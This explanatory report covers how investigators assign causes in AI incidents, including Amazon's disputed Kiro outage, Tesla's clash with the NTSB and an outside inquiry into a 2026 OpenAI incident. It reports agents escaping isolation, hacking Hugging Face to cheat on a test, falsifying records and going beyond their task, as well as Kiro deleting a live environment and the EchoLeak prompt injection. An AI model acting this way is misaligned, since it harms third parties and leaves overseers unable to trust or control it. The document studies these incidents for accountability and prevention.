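# Finding the Cause of an AI Incident: Environmental Triggers, Specification Gaps and Disputes over Blame

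## Why people who agree on the facts disagree about the cause

An AI incident is an event in which the use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm, such as a car crash, a wrecked database or an outage of an online service. The parties involved often agree on what happened but disagree about why. One side blames something outside the system, such as a user or a badly configured test, while the other blames the system's design, instructions or training. A small outage in December 2025 at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing division, led to a public dispute of this kind.

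In February 2026 the Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that an AWS system had gone down for 13 hours in mid-December. GeekWire, a technology news site, compared the newspaper's account with Amazon's. According to the newspaper, engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes to the system. Kiro can carry out actions for a user as well as suggest them, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". A senior AWS employee called this outage and another "small but entirely foreseeable", and said that engineers had let the agent resolve problems without human intervention.

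Amazon published a rebuttal saying the interruption was "the result of user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It blamed a misconfigured role (a named set of permissions that determines what its holder can change). Amazon said the interruption affected one service, Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer had inquired about it. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, the company also said that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that the involvement of AI tools was a coincidence.

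Some of the facts are in dispute too. Amazon called the newspaper's claim of a second AWS outage entirely false, and a spokesperson told GeekWire that the second event happened elsewhere in the company. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro deleted a production environment (a live system that customers use). Quinn (2026), a cloud-cost consultant, treats the deletion as fact in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*. But Amazon's defence does not depend on denying the deletion, so the two sides would disagree about the cause even if they agreed that it happened.

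### How both accounts can be true

If the engineer's role had been as narrow as Amazon expected and everything else had been the same, Kiro would have issued the same command, AWS would have refused it, and Cost Explorer would have stayed up. If the role had been too broad but Kiro had chosen a milder repair, Cost Explorer would also have stayed up, and the faulty role would have gone unnoticed, perhaps for years. Checking whether the harm would still have occurred if one factor had been different is called the counterfactual test. By this test, if the newspaper's sources are right, both the broad permissions and Kiro's decision were necessary for the outage.

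The incident also depended on somebody giving the job to an agent, and on no second person having to review the change. An investigator could look further back, since Engadget reports that Amazon's leadership had set a goal of 80 percent weekly use of Kiro and was tracking adoption closely.

So "user error" and "Kiro's decision" can both be correct. The newspaper's account conflicts only with the "not AI" part of Amazon's sentence. Amazon defends that part by arguing that the same issue could occur with any developer tool, or with a person working by hand. That is surely true of this kind of event, and it is a good reason to fix permissions, but it does not show that Kiro's choice made no difference on this occasion. According to the newspaper, Kiro deleted the environment, even though a tired engineer could have done the same. A headline that says only that AI caused the outage makes the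 opposite mistake, because it leaves out the access role's permissions.

Amazon's explanation is also incomplete. The role limited which commands AWS would accept, so an over-broad role explains why AWS accepted the deletion, but not why Kiro's approval prompt, a separate control, failed to prevent it. AWS told CRN, in *AWS Outage Was 'Not AI' Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*, that Kiro "requests authorization before taking any action" by default, and that users configure which actions it can take. Somebody may have approved the plan or switched the prompt off, or the prompt may not have covered that command. Kiro's public documentation describes a default "Autopilot" mode in which the agent carries out several steps by itself, though commands it does not recognise still need approval. The engineers' internal setup in December may have been different. Where the human error occurred,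 if there was one, depends on which of these things happened.

### The deleted reference to AI

Within three weeks Amazon was in a second such dispute, this time over its retail website. The site had four high-severity incidents in a single week, one of which kept shoppers out of checkout and their account information for six hours. The Financial Times viewed two versions of a document prepared for an internal meeting on the outages, according to Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*. The earlier version named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents since the third quarter of 2025, but that reference was deleted before the meeting. CNBC also viewed the document and reported the deletion, according to Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*.

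Amazon told Rogelberg (2026, *‘Proceed with caution’*) that the meeting was a regular weekly one. In a second public rebuttal, Amazon said that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools, that none involved AI-written code, and that AWS had no part in any of them. In that one incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, but Amazon said the cause was "unrelated to AI".

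Other internal documents, obtained by Business Insider, partly support Amazon's account. According to NDTV's summary of Business Insider's report, Amazon's AI assistant Q was one trigger of an outage on March 2 that lost Amazon about 120,000 orders. The far larger outage of March 5, with 6.3 million lost orders, reportedly came from a change that someone deployed without the formal documentation and approval process, and no AI tool was named in connection with it.

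Still, Amazon's reply covers only one week of incidents, while the deleted line was about a trend over several months. AI-assisted changes could have contributed to that trend even if they were involved in only one outage in early March. Amazon's post does not mention the deletion, so the reason for it is unknown. An editor may have removed the line because the evidence did not support it, or because it would look bad outside the company.

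"Unrelated to AI" is also an odd description of the wiki incident, because an AI tool turned an outdated page into advice. Amazon again picked two of the necessary conditions, the outdated page and the engineer's excessive trust, and called them the cause.

### Triggers, gaps and faults

A root cause is the factor that an analysis singles out as the origin of an incident. There are several kinds of candidate, and naming them makes the dispute over Kiro easier to follow.

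An environmental trigger is a condition outside the system that sets off the harmful behaviour on a particular occasion. Nolan describes a clear example, in which the engineer Alexey Grigorev was updating a website with Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. The trigger was a small setup mistake on a new laptop, outside the agent, which caused the automation to misidentify what was real and what was safe to delete. It erased the live site, including a database with years of course data, when it should only have cleaned up duplicates. Grigorev recovered the data with help from AWS support.

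Amazon's misconfigured role fits the definition more loosely, because a permission allows an action without prompting anyone to attempt it. The role set off the harm in the sense that it allowed Kiro's bad plan to cause an outage. Amazon has not explained why Kiro chose deletion as the best repair.

A specification gap is a missing, wrong or ambiguous requirement, instruction or training objective for what the system must do under some condition. If nothing in Kiro's instructions or training covered the deletion of live systems, for instance by requiring a separate confirmation, that was a specification gap. An implementation fault is a failure to do what an adequate specification required, such as deleting a live system despite a clear rule against it. An investigator would need Kiro's instructions and logs to tell which occurred, along with some test of what an adequate specification has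 to contain. Neither Amazon nor the newspaper has published the instructions or logs.

The labels also depend on where the investigator draws the boundary of the system. The role is part of the environment if the system is Kiro alone, but part of the system if that means AWS's whole procedure for changing live services. Under the wider boundary, the over-broad role is an implementation fault if an AWS rule required a narrower one, which Amazon's phrase "broader than expected" suggests but does not confirm. The lack of a compulsory second reviewer is a specification gap. Amazon's remedy fits this wider boundary, because the company went beyond correcting one role and made peer review mandatory for production access. The remedy is only a hint about the cause, since companies often add precautions that would not have prevented the last incident.

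### Three meanings of "environment"

The environment is whatever lies outside the system under investigation, and people who blame it may have quite different things in mind.

People often use "environment" to mean physical surroundings and other people, such as rain on a camera, a pedestrian, or another driver who runs a red light. These matter a great deal for cars and factory robots but hardly at all for the Cost Explorer outage.

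With software agents, they more often mean the deployment, which includes the users, the permissions they grant, and the tools and documents the agent can reach. Amazon's misconfigured role, Grigorev's laptop and the outdated wiki are all part of the deployment in this sense.

They may also mean a test setup, the artificial situation that evaluators build to see how a model behaves. A mistake in the setup can let an agent do real harm during what its developers thought was an exercise, and people disagree about whether to blame the model in such cases.

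The word "environment" can also cause confusion because software engineers use it for a running collection of servers, data and settings, which is what Kiro reportedly deleted. In the December outage, it could therefore mean either what was deleted or the deployment, with its faulty role, that helped cause the deletion.

It matters what a writer means by "environment", because different people control different parts of it. Nobody controls the weather, but the company that deploys an agent sets its permissions, and the developer often builds the tests. "The environment was to blame" can therefore mean that nobody was at fault, that the deployer was, or that the developer was. In the December outage, Amazon was the developer, the deployer and the employer. Calling the outage user error kept the blame within the company but moved it from a product Amazon sells to a member of its staff.

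### What naming a cause is for

When several conditions were all necessary for an outage, the facts alone don't determine which one was the cause. People choose one based on how they plan to use the answer.

Someone who wants to prevent a recurrence looks for a factor that the organisation can change to stop many future incidents. *Why you should develop a correction of error (COE)* describes AWS's procedure for this to customers, and states that its purpose is not to assign blame. The procedure's central technique is the "five whys", in which the analyst asks why the problem happened, then why that cause occurred, and so on until the whole chain is clear. In the guide's example, the analyst traces a harmful action to a typo, the typo to a lack of validation, and the lack of validation to a process and a tool that never provided for it. If an answer is "human error", the analyst must ask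 why the error was possible.

For the December outage, the procedure might go like this. Cost Explorer failed because Kiro deleted its environment. Kiro could delete it because the engineer's role was too broad. The broad role was enough because nobody else had to approve the change. "User error" stops at the second step, and AWS's *REL12-BP02 Perform post-incident analysis* lists finding only human errors, and providing no training or automation to prevent them, among common bad practices. Amazon's engineers evidently reached the third step, since they introduced mandatory peer review, which addresses it. But in its public statement, Amazon gave the broad role as the cause and described peer review as an extra safeguard.

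*Why I don't like "Correction of Error"* (2025), a post on the software blog Surfing Complexity, objects to the procedure's name. It argues that people who look for errors will find them but miss how existing defects interact with other behaviour in the system, because an unexpected interaction is not an "error". The objection has some force here. An over-broad role and an agent that tends to make drastic repairs could each go months without causing trouble, and a review that corrects the role may never examine how the two interacted.

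To assign liability, a court or an insurer needs to find a person or company that owed a duty and failed in it. Kiro cannot pay damages, so they would ask who granted the role, who let the agent run unattended and what those people could have foreseen. The AWS employee's use of the word "foreseeable" would therefore matter a good deal to a lawyer. Kiro's documentation includes a warning never to switch on blanket approval of the agent's tools in production. If an outside customer had ignored that warning and suffered the same outage, the customer would probably bear much of the blame, even if the agent had behaved exactly as it did at AWS.

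Someone judging whether the model is safe cares less about the mistake in one engineer's permissions, because the next deployment will contain some other mistake. They need to know what the agent tends to do when a mistake leaves it free to do damage, including whether it chooses a destructive repair where a mild one would work, and whether it checks or asks first. Amazon's comparison of Kiro with any other developer tool is weak for this purpose, because an ordinary script deletes only what its author told it to delete. If the newspaper's sources are right, Kiro chose deletion for itself, and correcting the engineer's permissions would leave that tendency in place. But a single outage is little evidence of a tendency. Finding out whether Kiro often resorts to deletion or did so once would take many runs of the same task with the same permissions.

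## Who investigates, what they may see and what each party gains

Only Amazon could run that test properly, because only Amazon has the engineer's settings, Kiro's internal instructions and the logs. After an AI incident, the company with the most to lose from the answer usually also holds the evidence. Anyone starting an investigation, or judging the report of one, should therefore first find out who did the work and what they could see.

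The company can investigate itself, as Amazon did. It can let outsiders in on terms it sets, as OpenAI did in the summer of 2026. Or a public body with legal powers can take charge, as the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) does after plane crashes and some road crashes.

A company has the quickest and fullest access to its own systems, and its engineers know where to look. But Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) point out in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that developers have weak incentives to share some of their findings and may not use the best methods of causal analysis. If the analysis stays inside the company, nobody else can check it.

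### The NTSB party system

A vehicle's manufacturer knows it better than an NTSB investigator does, so the agency designates the manufacturer, and other organisations with useful technical knowledge, as "parties" to the investigation. Their specialists help gather the facts and can propose findings, but the NTSB alone decides the probable cause, its formal statement of why the accident happened.

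Party representatives certify on the NTSB's form that they are there to assist the safety investigation and not to prepare for litigation. No one who holds a legal position or represents claimants or insurers can represent a party. NTSB guidance (2024) describes a progress meeting every evening that is closed to journalists and to the parties' attorneys and communications staff. The federal regulation, which FindLaw reproduces, allows the NTSB to share one party's confidential information with the others. Parties also agree not to release investigative information themselves.

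Tesla lost its place as a party to an NTSB crash investigation in 2018 for releasing information. On March 23, a Tesla Model X hit a highway barrier near Mountain View, California, killing its driver, Walter Huang. Tesla said that Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, was on just before the crash. According to Fox Business' *Tesla, NTSB clash over fatal car crash probe*, the company blamed driver error in a blog post on March 30 and again in a later statement.

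In a letter to Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, the NTSB (2018) described how it removed Tesla as a party to the investigation. On April 6 the agency's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, spoke to Musk by phone about an earlier release of crash data and warned him that the NTSB typically removes parties that break the rules. Musk replied that Tesla wanted to stay. Around April 10 Tesla issued another press statement without consulting the agency. Sumwalt wrote that the statement was incomplete and "speculated as to the cause" of the crash. He told Musk of Tesla's removal on April 11.

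Tesla, however, said it had withdrawn because it couldn't accept an agreement that prevented the release of information for over a year, according to a timeline in Fortune (2018). It also accused the NTSB of giving incomplete information to the press. Korosec (2018), in *Tesla Withdraws From NTSB Fatal Model X Crash Investigation*, reported that Tesla withdrew to pre-empt its removal, which would explain why each side claimed to have ended the arrangement.

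The complaint about delay deserves some weight, because the NTSB did not adopt a probable cause until February 2020 and other people were driving with Autopilot all that time. But in a statement quoted in AutoConnectedCar (2018), Sumwalt said that nothing in the agreement stops a company from acting swiftly against a threat to public safety. Tesla could have changed Autopilot without commenting on Huang. Tesla's early statements blamed the driver and defended Autopilot's safety, but the NTSB's probable cause named both Autopilot, which had steered the car out of its lane, and Huang's distraction and over-reliance on the system. The NTSB also listed Tesla's ineffective monitoring of the driver's attention as a contributing factor.

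After removing Tesla as a party to the investigation, the NTSB still expected it to answer requests for data, and Tesla remained a party to two other investigations. An agency that can issue subpoenas can expel a company that breaks the rules and still get its data, unlike investigators who depend on the company's invitation.

### Three outsiders at OpenAI

No such agency investigates AI incidents in the United States. In July 2026, during internal cybersecurity tests, OpenAI's agents escaped their isolation, worked together to hack the AI platform Hugging Face, hoping to cheat on the test, and falsified parts of their records. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* reports that Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI believe no government agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate what happened. As far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident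 had done so with OpenAI's consent.

Three of those people were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of their investigation in detail. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between late July and mid-August, and published on August 26.

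OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from June 26 to July 13, and almost everything the investigators read came from July 7 or later. Agents had been using unauthorised channels in training since May and went on compromising OpenAI's own systems after July 13, but the agreement excluded activity before June 26 and after July 13. It also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security damage, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes.

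Six of the seven questions in the agreement concerned the models involved, their instructions, the order of events, the agents' reasoning, and whether the agents had concealed their actions or collaborated. These closely resembled questions METR had published a day earlier in a proposal for such inquiries. The seventh, which OpenAI asked for, was whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour. The agreement left out three topics from METR's proposal: whether the incident was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances, and how the behaviour arose in training.

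This selection limited which causes the investigators could examine. They could study the test setup, which is part of the environment, but not the agents' training, the most obvious candidate inside the system. They found that the test had contributed. Its creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the target programs are impossible to break into in the way the task demands, and an impossible task drives an agent to look for ways to cheat. But that doesn't explain why these agents attacked another company instead of giving up. One OpenAI researcher mentioned that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they followed one another's requests, but investigating that was out of scope.

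The evidence also arrived late. On the first visit, which was meant to be the only one, OpenAI provided about 80 transcripts (step-by-step records of what an agent reasoned and did) and later about 200 more. The full set of messages between the agents arrived late on the final day. Wijk and colleagues wrote in their first draft that they couldn't draw confident conclusions.

On the second visit, the investigators checked how complete their evidence was by picking messages at random and searching for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They could trace three of 15 messages about the attack. OpenAI repeated the test with a larger sample and estimated that the investigators' transcripts covered roughly 30 percent of the activity. It then invited them back and gave them about 1,200 transcripts, some of which they already had. This time they traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact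 action. If the inquiry had ended after the planned two days, the investigators would have had only a minority of the relevant records.

Even on their third visit, the three investigators couldn't run the model behind about 95 percent of the attacking agents. OpenAI said that it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. The investigators therefore couldn't resample the model, which means rerunning it from a point in the recorded incident, often with the record edited, to see whether its behaviour changes. There were also more than a thousand very long transcripts, too many for three people to read in six days. They handed most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5 percent or so of the attacking agents, and wrote that they couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

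OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report, apart from the general scope and terms of the work. Wijk and colleagues state that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. One noted redaction concerns how OpenAI trained and used the main model, which a reader interested in causes would most want to know about.

### Whether the terms were too narrow

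In September Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) wrote to OpenAI, citing the New York Times, that it had dictated the terms and allowed data from only a single week. The agreed period was 18 days, although nearly all the records the investigators read came from a single week. He also asked whether OpenAI had denied the investigators any information. They had requested broader data on August 3, but offered to proceed without it if they could describe the gap. OpenAI accepted, saying that the full data would take substantially longer to assemble, and on August 15 it supplied a narrower but nearly complete set. OpenAI did restrict the questions and the dates, but the investigators eventually had most of the agents' activity within those limits.

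OpenAI deserves a good deal of credit here. It brought outsiders in while its own investigation was still running and tripled the length of their stay. Nine of its researchers answered questions in some depth, and it raised the limits on the investigators' use of its models tenfold. It also gave reasons for the dates: a model gained administrator access to an internal system on the first, and the final meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on the last. Wijk and colleagues called the exercise an excellent precedent. OpenAI has since admitted outsiders for longer. METR's list of its own work includes a three-week exercise, reported in October, in which one METR employee and one Redwood employee looked for weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring.

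OpenAI also published its own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on August 26, covering much of what the outsiders could not examine. OpenAI admits that an internal team noticed unauthorised messages and internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not know how significant this was. It also admits that it was not monitoring its models' reasoning during these tests. OpenAI says that the monitoring it had in place by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Elaborate cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and the training then reinforced it. OpenAI says this may have contributed to what the model did in July.

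These admissions are embarrassing for OpenAI, which makes them easier to believe. However, Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's account before publication, and checking it was outside their scope. OpenAI says it worked with external advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate its understanding. Readers therefore have an independent source for much of what the agents did, but they have to rely mainly on OpenAI for how training shaped the agents.

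### The evidence a causal claim needs

Ezell and colleagues sort the possible causes of an agent incident into three groups. System factors stay the same from one use to the next and include training data, learning methods, the developer's standing instructions and the scaffolding, which is the code that connects a model to its tools. Contextual factors are specific to a particular use and consist of the task, the tools and the information the agent relies on. Cognitive errors are the agent's visible failures to notice something, understand it, choose well or carry out the choice. The term doesn't imply that the agent has, or lacks, a human-like mind.

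| Possible cause | What an investigator needs | What METR and Redwood had at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| System factors | Documentation and change logs; scaffolding code and its logs; access to the same version of the model | No access to the main model; the origins of the behaviour in training out of scope |
| Contextual factors | User prompts; outside information the agent read; each tool's version, permissions, state and errors | The agents' instructions and messages; further data from OpenAI's infrastructure only on request |
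| Cognitive errors | The agent's recorded reasoning, responses and actions, with timestamps | About 1,300 transcripts with raw reasoning; the timing of most actions estimated |

The groups overlap. A badly chosen training reward is part of the system, but it also reflects somebody's idea of the task. Ezell and colleagues suggest classifying it under whichever group best helps to find a remedy. This is sensible for prevention, but it won't settle a dispute over blame, since each party will prefer a different group.

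Their example of EchoLeak, a security flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows how much an analyst can learn from public information. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data. From the public advisories, an analyst can identify the malicious email as a contextual factor and the failure of Copilot's filters as a system factor. The advisories don't show whether Copilot mistook the hidden text for a genuine request or recognised it as malicious and obeyed anyway. Finding out requires Copilot's logs and recorded reasoning, and even then there is some doubt, because a model's written reasoning doesn't always match how it reached its answer.

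Records can also disappear before anyone asks for them. Ezell and colleagues note that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that some customers have agreements under which developers keep nothing. Repairs can destroy evidence too. When OpenAI rebuilt the affected system in early July, before it understood what was happening, it erased all the agents' earlier messages. Investigators should therefore begin by asking everyone to preserve what they have, including the model itself.

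In July 2026 METR proposed investigations that would draw on more than transcripts. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes two parts. The first covers the behaviour itself, including the conditions, the safeguards and any deception. The second covers its origins, including whether particular training runs reinforced it and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. Investigators would need to run the models in similar situations, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. Ideally they would also train models with parts of the data removed to see whether the behaviour changes. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months and suggests narrower first inquiries to establish the basic facts. The work at OpenAI was a first inquiry of this kind, and much of the investigation into origins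 has yet to be done.

### What each party gains

A manufacturer usually gains when the blame falls on a user or on unusual conditions, because it can keep selling the product without a recall. Tesla's statements about driver error fit this pattern. An operator, such as a taxi fleet or a business that deploys an agent, prefers a finding that the product was defective, since it may then recover its losses from the manufacturer. The manufacturer and the operator both benefit if the cause is found to be a freak condition that nobody could have foreseen. The supplier of a sensor or a piece of software prefers a finding that its part met the specification and that somebody else used it wrongly.

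Regulators also have a stake in the findings. A finding that a company broke a rule lets the regulator enforce the rule without having to defend it. If the company followed every rule and people were still hurt, the gap may lie in the regulator's own requirements. An agency that wants wider powers might welcome that conclusion, but one that approved the product probably won't. The NTSB is freer than most agencies to say that the rules were inadequate, because it only makes recommendations and doesn't write the rules.

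To be compensated, victims and their families generally need the cause traced to someone who owed a duty and has the money to pay. If the cause is bad weather, they have nobody to sue, and if a dead driver is found at fault, the family can receive less. The NTSB bars anyone who represents claimants or insurers from taking part in its investigations, so the family has no place in an investigation that usually includes the manufacturer.

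These are only tendencies. A developer can even gain from a story in which its own model is to blame, if the story makes the model sound powerful. The security expert Marcus Hutchins told Straight Arrow that OpenAI's first disclosure of the hack was "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second" (*Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*).

The person nearest to the machine often has the least power in these disputes. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how that person tends to take the blame despite having had little control over what the technology did. This protects the technology, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a collision. Her cases include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 loss of Air France Flight 447. Automation handles the routine work and leaves a person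 to deal with whatever it can't. That person may have little time, poor information and less practice than before, and is also the last to touch the controls.

To check for this, an investigator can ask what the person could see, how long they had to act, and whether they had the authority to stop the system. Elish's idea doesn't mean that every operator is blameless. The NTSB found that Huang was distracted, probably by a game on his phone, and that Tesla's monitoring did too little about distraction. With AI agents, the nearest human may be an engineer who approved a long plan without reading all of it. People can also blame the model itself by saying "the AI went rogue." Nobody can sue a model, and blaming it draws attention away from the people who ran it without the usual monitoring.

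### Blame-free inquiry and accountability

The NTSB has its rules about lawyers because people tell investigators more when they don't expect to suffer for it, and what they say may prevent another accident. Federal law also keeps the NTSB's reports out of civil suits for damages, although litigants can use the underlying facts.

Wijk and colleagues felt a similar pressure without any such law. To their credit, they wrote that their work might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this possibility affected their judgement calls in drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. An investigator who needs a company's goodwill has a reason to go easy on it, even if nobody asks them to.

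The case for accountability is that a company that skips a safeguard should be held responsible for the harm, because otherwise other people bear it and the company has less reason to change. A friendly voluntary inquiry can also make a compulsory one seem unnecessary. Aviation safety specialists use the term "just culture" for a compromise that protects staff who report honest mistakes but not those who act recklessly. This seems right for individuals. An engineer who admits to a wrong setting needs that protection much more than a company that chose to run a dangerous test without monitoring.

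The two aims conflict less when different bodies pursue them. The NTSB looks for causes while courts deal with liability. Arnold and Llerena want Congress to create a similar federal body for AI, with the power to compel documents and testimony, clear triggers for opening an investigation and legal protection for certain confidential information. Investigators would then not have to rely on companies' goodwill. However, Tesla's objection about delay would be stronger for AI, since companies replace their models within months and a finding after two years might concern a model that nobody runs any more. A quick first inquiry of the kind METR suggests would help. For now, the pressure comes from individual politicians. In addition to Blumenthal's letter, Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions and planned a subcommittee investigation, according to IAPP, a privacy professionals' association.

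### Conduct and motive

Knowing what a party stood to gain from an action doesn't establish why it acted. Sumwalt's letter documents that Tesla issued a press statement days after the NTSB warned it not to. Tesla's explanation was transparency, and the idea that it was protecting its sales is an inference. OpenAI's agreement with METR and Redwood left out how the behaviour arose in training. A wish to hide something would explain the omission, but so would the two-day timetable, and OpenAI published its own findings about training, which fits badly with concealment.

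Investigators need the same caution about the agents. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, argues that a bad action alone doesn't show that a model knowingly acted against its developer's wishes. It adds that researchers who looked into alarming behaviour have largely found benign explanations. The evidence at OpenAI went beyond the agents' actions, because some agents had written in their reasoning, before they joined the attack, that it was outside their task. For a company, the equivalent evidence would be internal messages about how it chose the scope of an inquiry. Blumenthal asked OpenAI why it had provided data for only a limited period. Without internal messages about that choice, an investigator can record the limits OpenAI set but can't determine why it set them.

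## Reconstructing the sequence of events, and where an event chain misleads

Once investigators have secured the records, they put the events in order, usually as an event chain, an account in which each event leads to the next. An invented accident shows how analysts build one, and how two careful people can reach different conclusions about the cause.

A warehouse robot carries crates and uses a camera to avoid people. Late one afternoon, low sun shines through an open loading door and turns the camera's image white. The robot's software finds no obstacle in the white image, so the robot drives on and hits a worker who has stepped into the aisle, breaking her leg.

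### Building the timeline

In *Handbook for Learning Lessons from Chemical Incidents*, Wood and Allford (2025) describe an investigator's evidence as what the investigator sees, reads and hears from people. They advise confirming information from two different sources, and doing it soon, because memories fade and people tidy up the scene. For the warehouse, the result might look like this.

| Time | Who or what | Event | Evidence |
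|---|---|---|---|
| 15:40 | Truck driver | Opens the west loading door and leaves it open | Door controller; interview |
| 16:07:10 | Robot | Turns into aisle 6, facing the door | Robot's log; security video |
| 16:07:12 | Camera | Image turns white | Saved images; robot's log |
| 16:07:13 | Worker | Steps into the aisle to pick up a box | Security video; interview |
| 16:07:15 | Robot | Hits the worker at normal speed | Robot's log; security video |

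A difference of one second in the timeline can change the explanation. If the worker stepped out before the image turned white, the robot should already have detected her, and the glare would explain much less. The robot's clock may run 40 seconds behind the security video's, but the analyst can align the two records using the impact, which appears in both. Investigators of AI agents, including those at OpenAI, have the same difficulty with timing.

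A timeline shows only the order of events. To find out which earlier events mattered, the analyst applies the counterfactual test, which lawyers call the but-for test, to each link. The analyst imagines a world as similar as possible to the real one, but without the earlier event, and asks whether the later event would still have happened. *Root Cause Analysis* (Ladkin, 2012) traces the engineers' version of this test to the philosopher David Lewis.

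The glare passes the test, because without it the robot would almost certainly have stopped. Its log shows it stopping for people in the same aisle all morning. The worker's missing reflective vest, which a manager might point out, made no difference, because a camera that registers only white would have missed the vest too.

The test also lets in useless factors. If another robot delayed this one by ten seconds at the previous junction, that delay was necessary for the accident, because without it the robot would have passed before the worker stepped out. But preventing such delays wouldn't make the warehouse safer.

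### The five whys

The five whys, the technique at the centre of AWS's procedure, comes from Toyota. In the best-known example, from a book by the Toyota engineer Taiichi Ohno, a machine stops because an overload blew a fuse. The analyst traces the overload to a dry bearing, then to a weak lubrication pump, a worn pump shaft and a missing strainer, which let in metal scrap. Lean Blog's *Even Ohno’s Classic “5 Whys” Example Deserves Another Why* (2026) points out that the example contains seven whys, because the first and last answers each contain two steps. It also argues that the chain stops too early, because somebody might have taken the strainer to repair another machine when the stockroom had run out, in which case the remedy is to keep more spares.

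The technique produces a single line of causes. At most steps, though, "why?" has several true answers, and the analyst follows only one.

Suppose an analyst asks why the robot hit the worker. The robot didn't detect her because the image was white, and the image was white because the sun shone into the camera. If the analyst stops there, the root cause is the sun, an environmental trigger. If the analyst goes on to ask why sunlight turned the whole image white, and finds that this camera performs poorly in strong light, the root cause becomes the camera supplier's product.

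Her colleague asks instead why the robot kept moving when it couldn't see. He finds that there was no requirement for it to stop when the image was unusable, which is a specification gap. The engineers had written the requirements for a warehouse without windows, and nobody had surveyed this one because the buyer had cut the survey to save money. He can end his explanation at the missing requirement or trace it back to the buyer's decision to cut the survey.

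All four answers are true, and each probably passes the but-for test. But each leads to a different remedy (a blind on the door, a better camera, a new software rule or a survey of every site), and different people would have to pay for them.

Hospitals use the five whys widely, but the journal article *The problem with ‘5 whys’* (2017) states that the technique's popularity does not rest on any evidence that it works. According to ECRI's *Should We Be Asking “Why Aren’t We Questioning This Method?”* (2017), the article also criticizes analysts for relying on "off-the-cuff deduction" instead of observation. This criticism is partly about careless use, since Ohno himself told people to go and look at the machine. However, an analyst who looks carefully may still follow only one of several true answers to a "why".

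### Fault trees

A fault tree keeps the alternatives. Engineers mostly draw one before a system goes into use, to work out how an unwanted event could happen. They write that event at the top and connect it to its possible causes through gates. Under an AND gate, the event happens only if everything below it happens. Under an OR gate, any one of the things below is enough. A simplified tree for the robot could look like this:

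- The robot hits a person (AND)
  - A person is in its path
  - The robot doesn't stop (OR)
    - The brakes fail
    - The software misses a person in a clear image
    - The robot drives on without a usable image (AND)
      - The image is unusable (OR: glare, a dirty lens, a broken cable)
      - No rule makes the robot stop when the image is unusable

The tree helps in choosing a remedy. A blind on the door removes one of the three ways to lose the image, while a rule that stops the robot covers all three.

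Engineers can also use the gates to calculate probabilities. If the causes are independent, engineers multiply their probabilities under an AND gate. Under an OR gate, they can roughly add the probabilities if these are small. Suppose glare blinds the camera on one trip in 200 and a person is in the robot's path on one trip in 500. If the two are independent and there is no stop rule, glare would lead to a collision about once in 100,000 trips. But the door is open while people load trucks, which is also when the aisle is busiest. If somebody is in the path on one in 100 of the trips with glare, the collision rate is one in 20,000 trips, five times as high.

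Ladkin notes that fault trees can also be invaluable after an accident. The investigator can cross off the branches that the evidence rules out, such as brake failure if the robot's log shows that the brakes worked. But a tree contains only what its designers thought of. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, warns in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that fault trees are inadequate if they focus on component failures. Nothing broke in the warehouse. The camera performed as its supplier had promised and the software met its requirements, so a tree of broken parts would have missed this accident.

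### Why-Because Analysis

Ladkin's own method, Why-Because Analysis, deals only with the accident that actually happened. The analyst collects the relevant facts, both events and lasting conditions, and uses the counterfactual test to find the accident's immediate necessary factors. They then look for the factors behind each of those, and so on, drawing an arrow from every factor to whatever it helped cause. The result is a branching graph, which Ladkin says typically has 30 to 120 boxes for a commercial aviation accident.

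A further test checks whether the list of factors is complete. The analyst asks whether all of them could have been present without the accident, and if so, a factor is missing. Suppose the warehouse graph lists a moving robot, a worker in its path and a white image as the immediate factors. All three could have been present without a collision if the software had stopped the robot when the image turned white. The analyst therefore has to add that the software had no such rule, which the first analyst did not find using the five whys.

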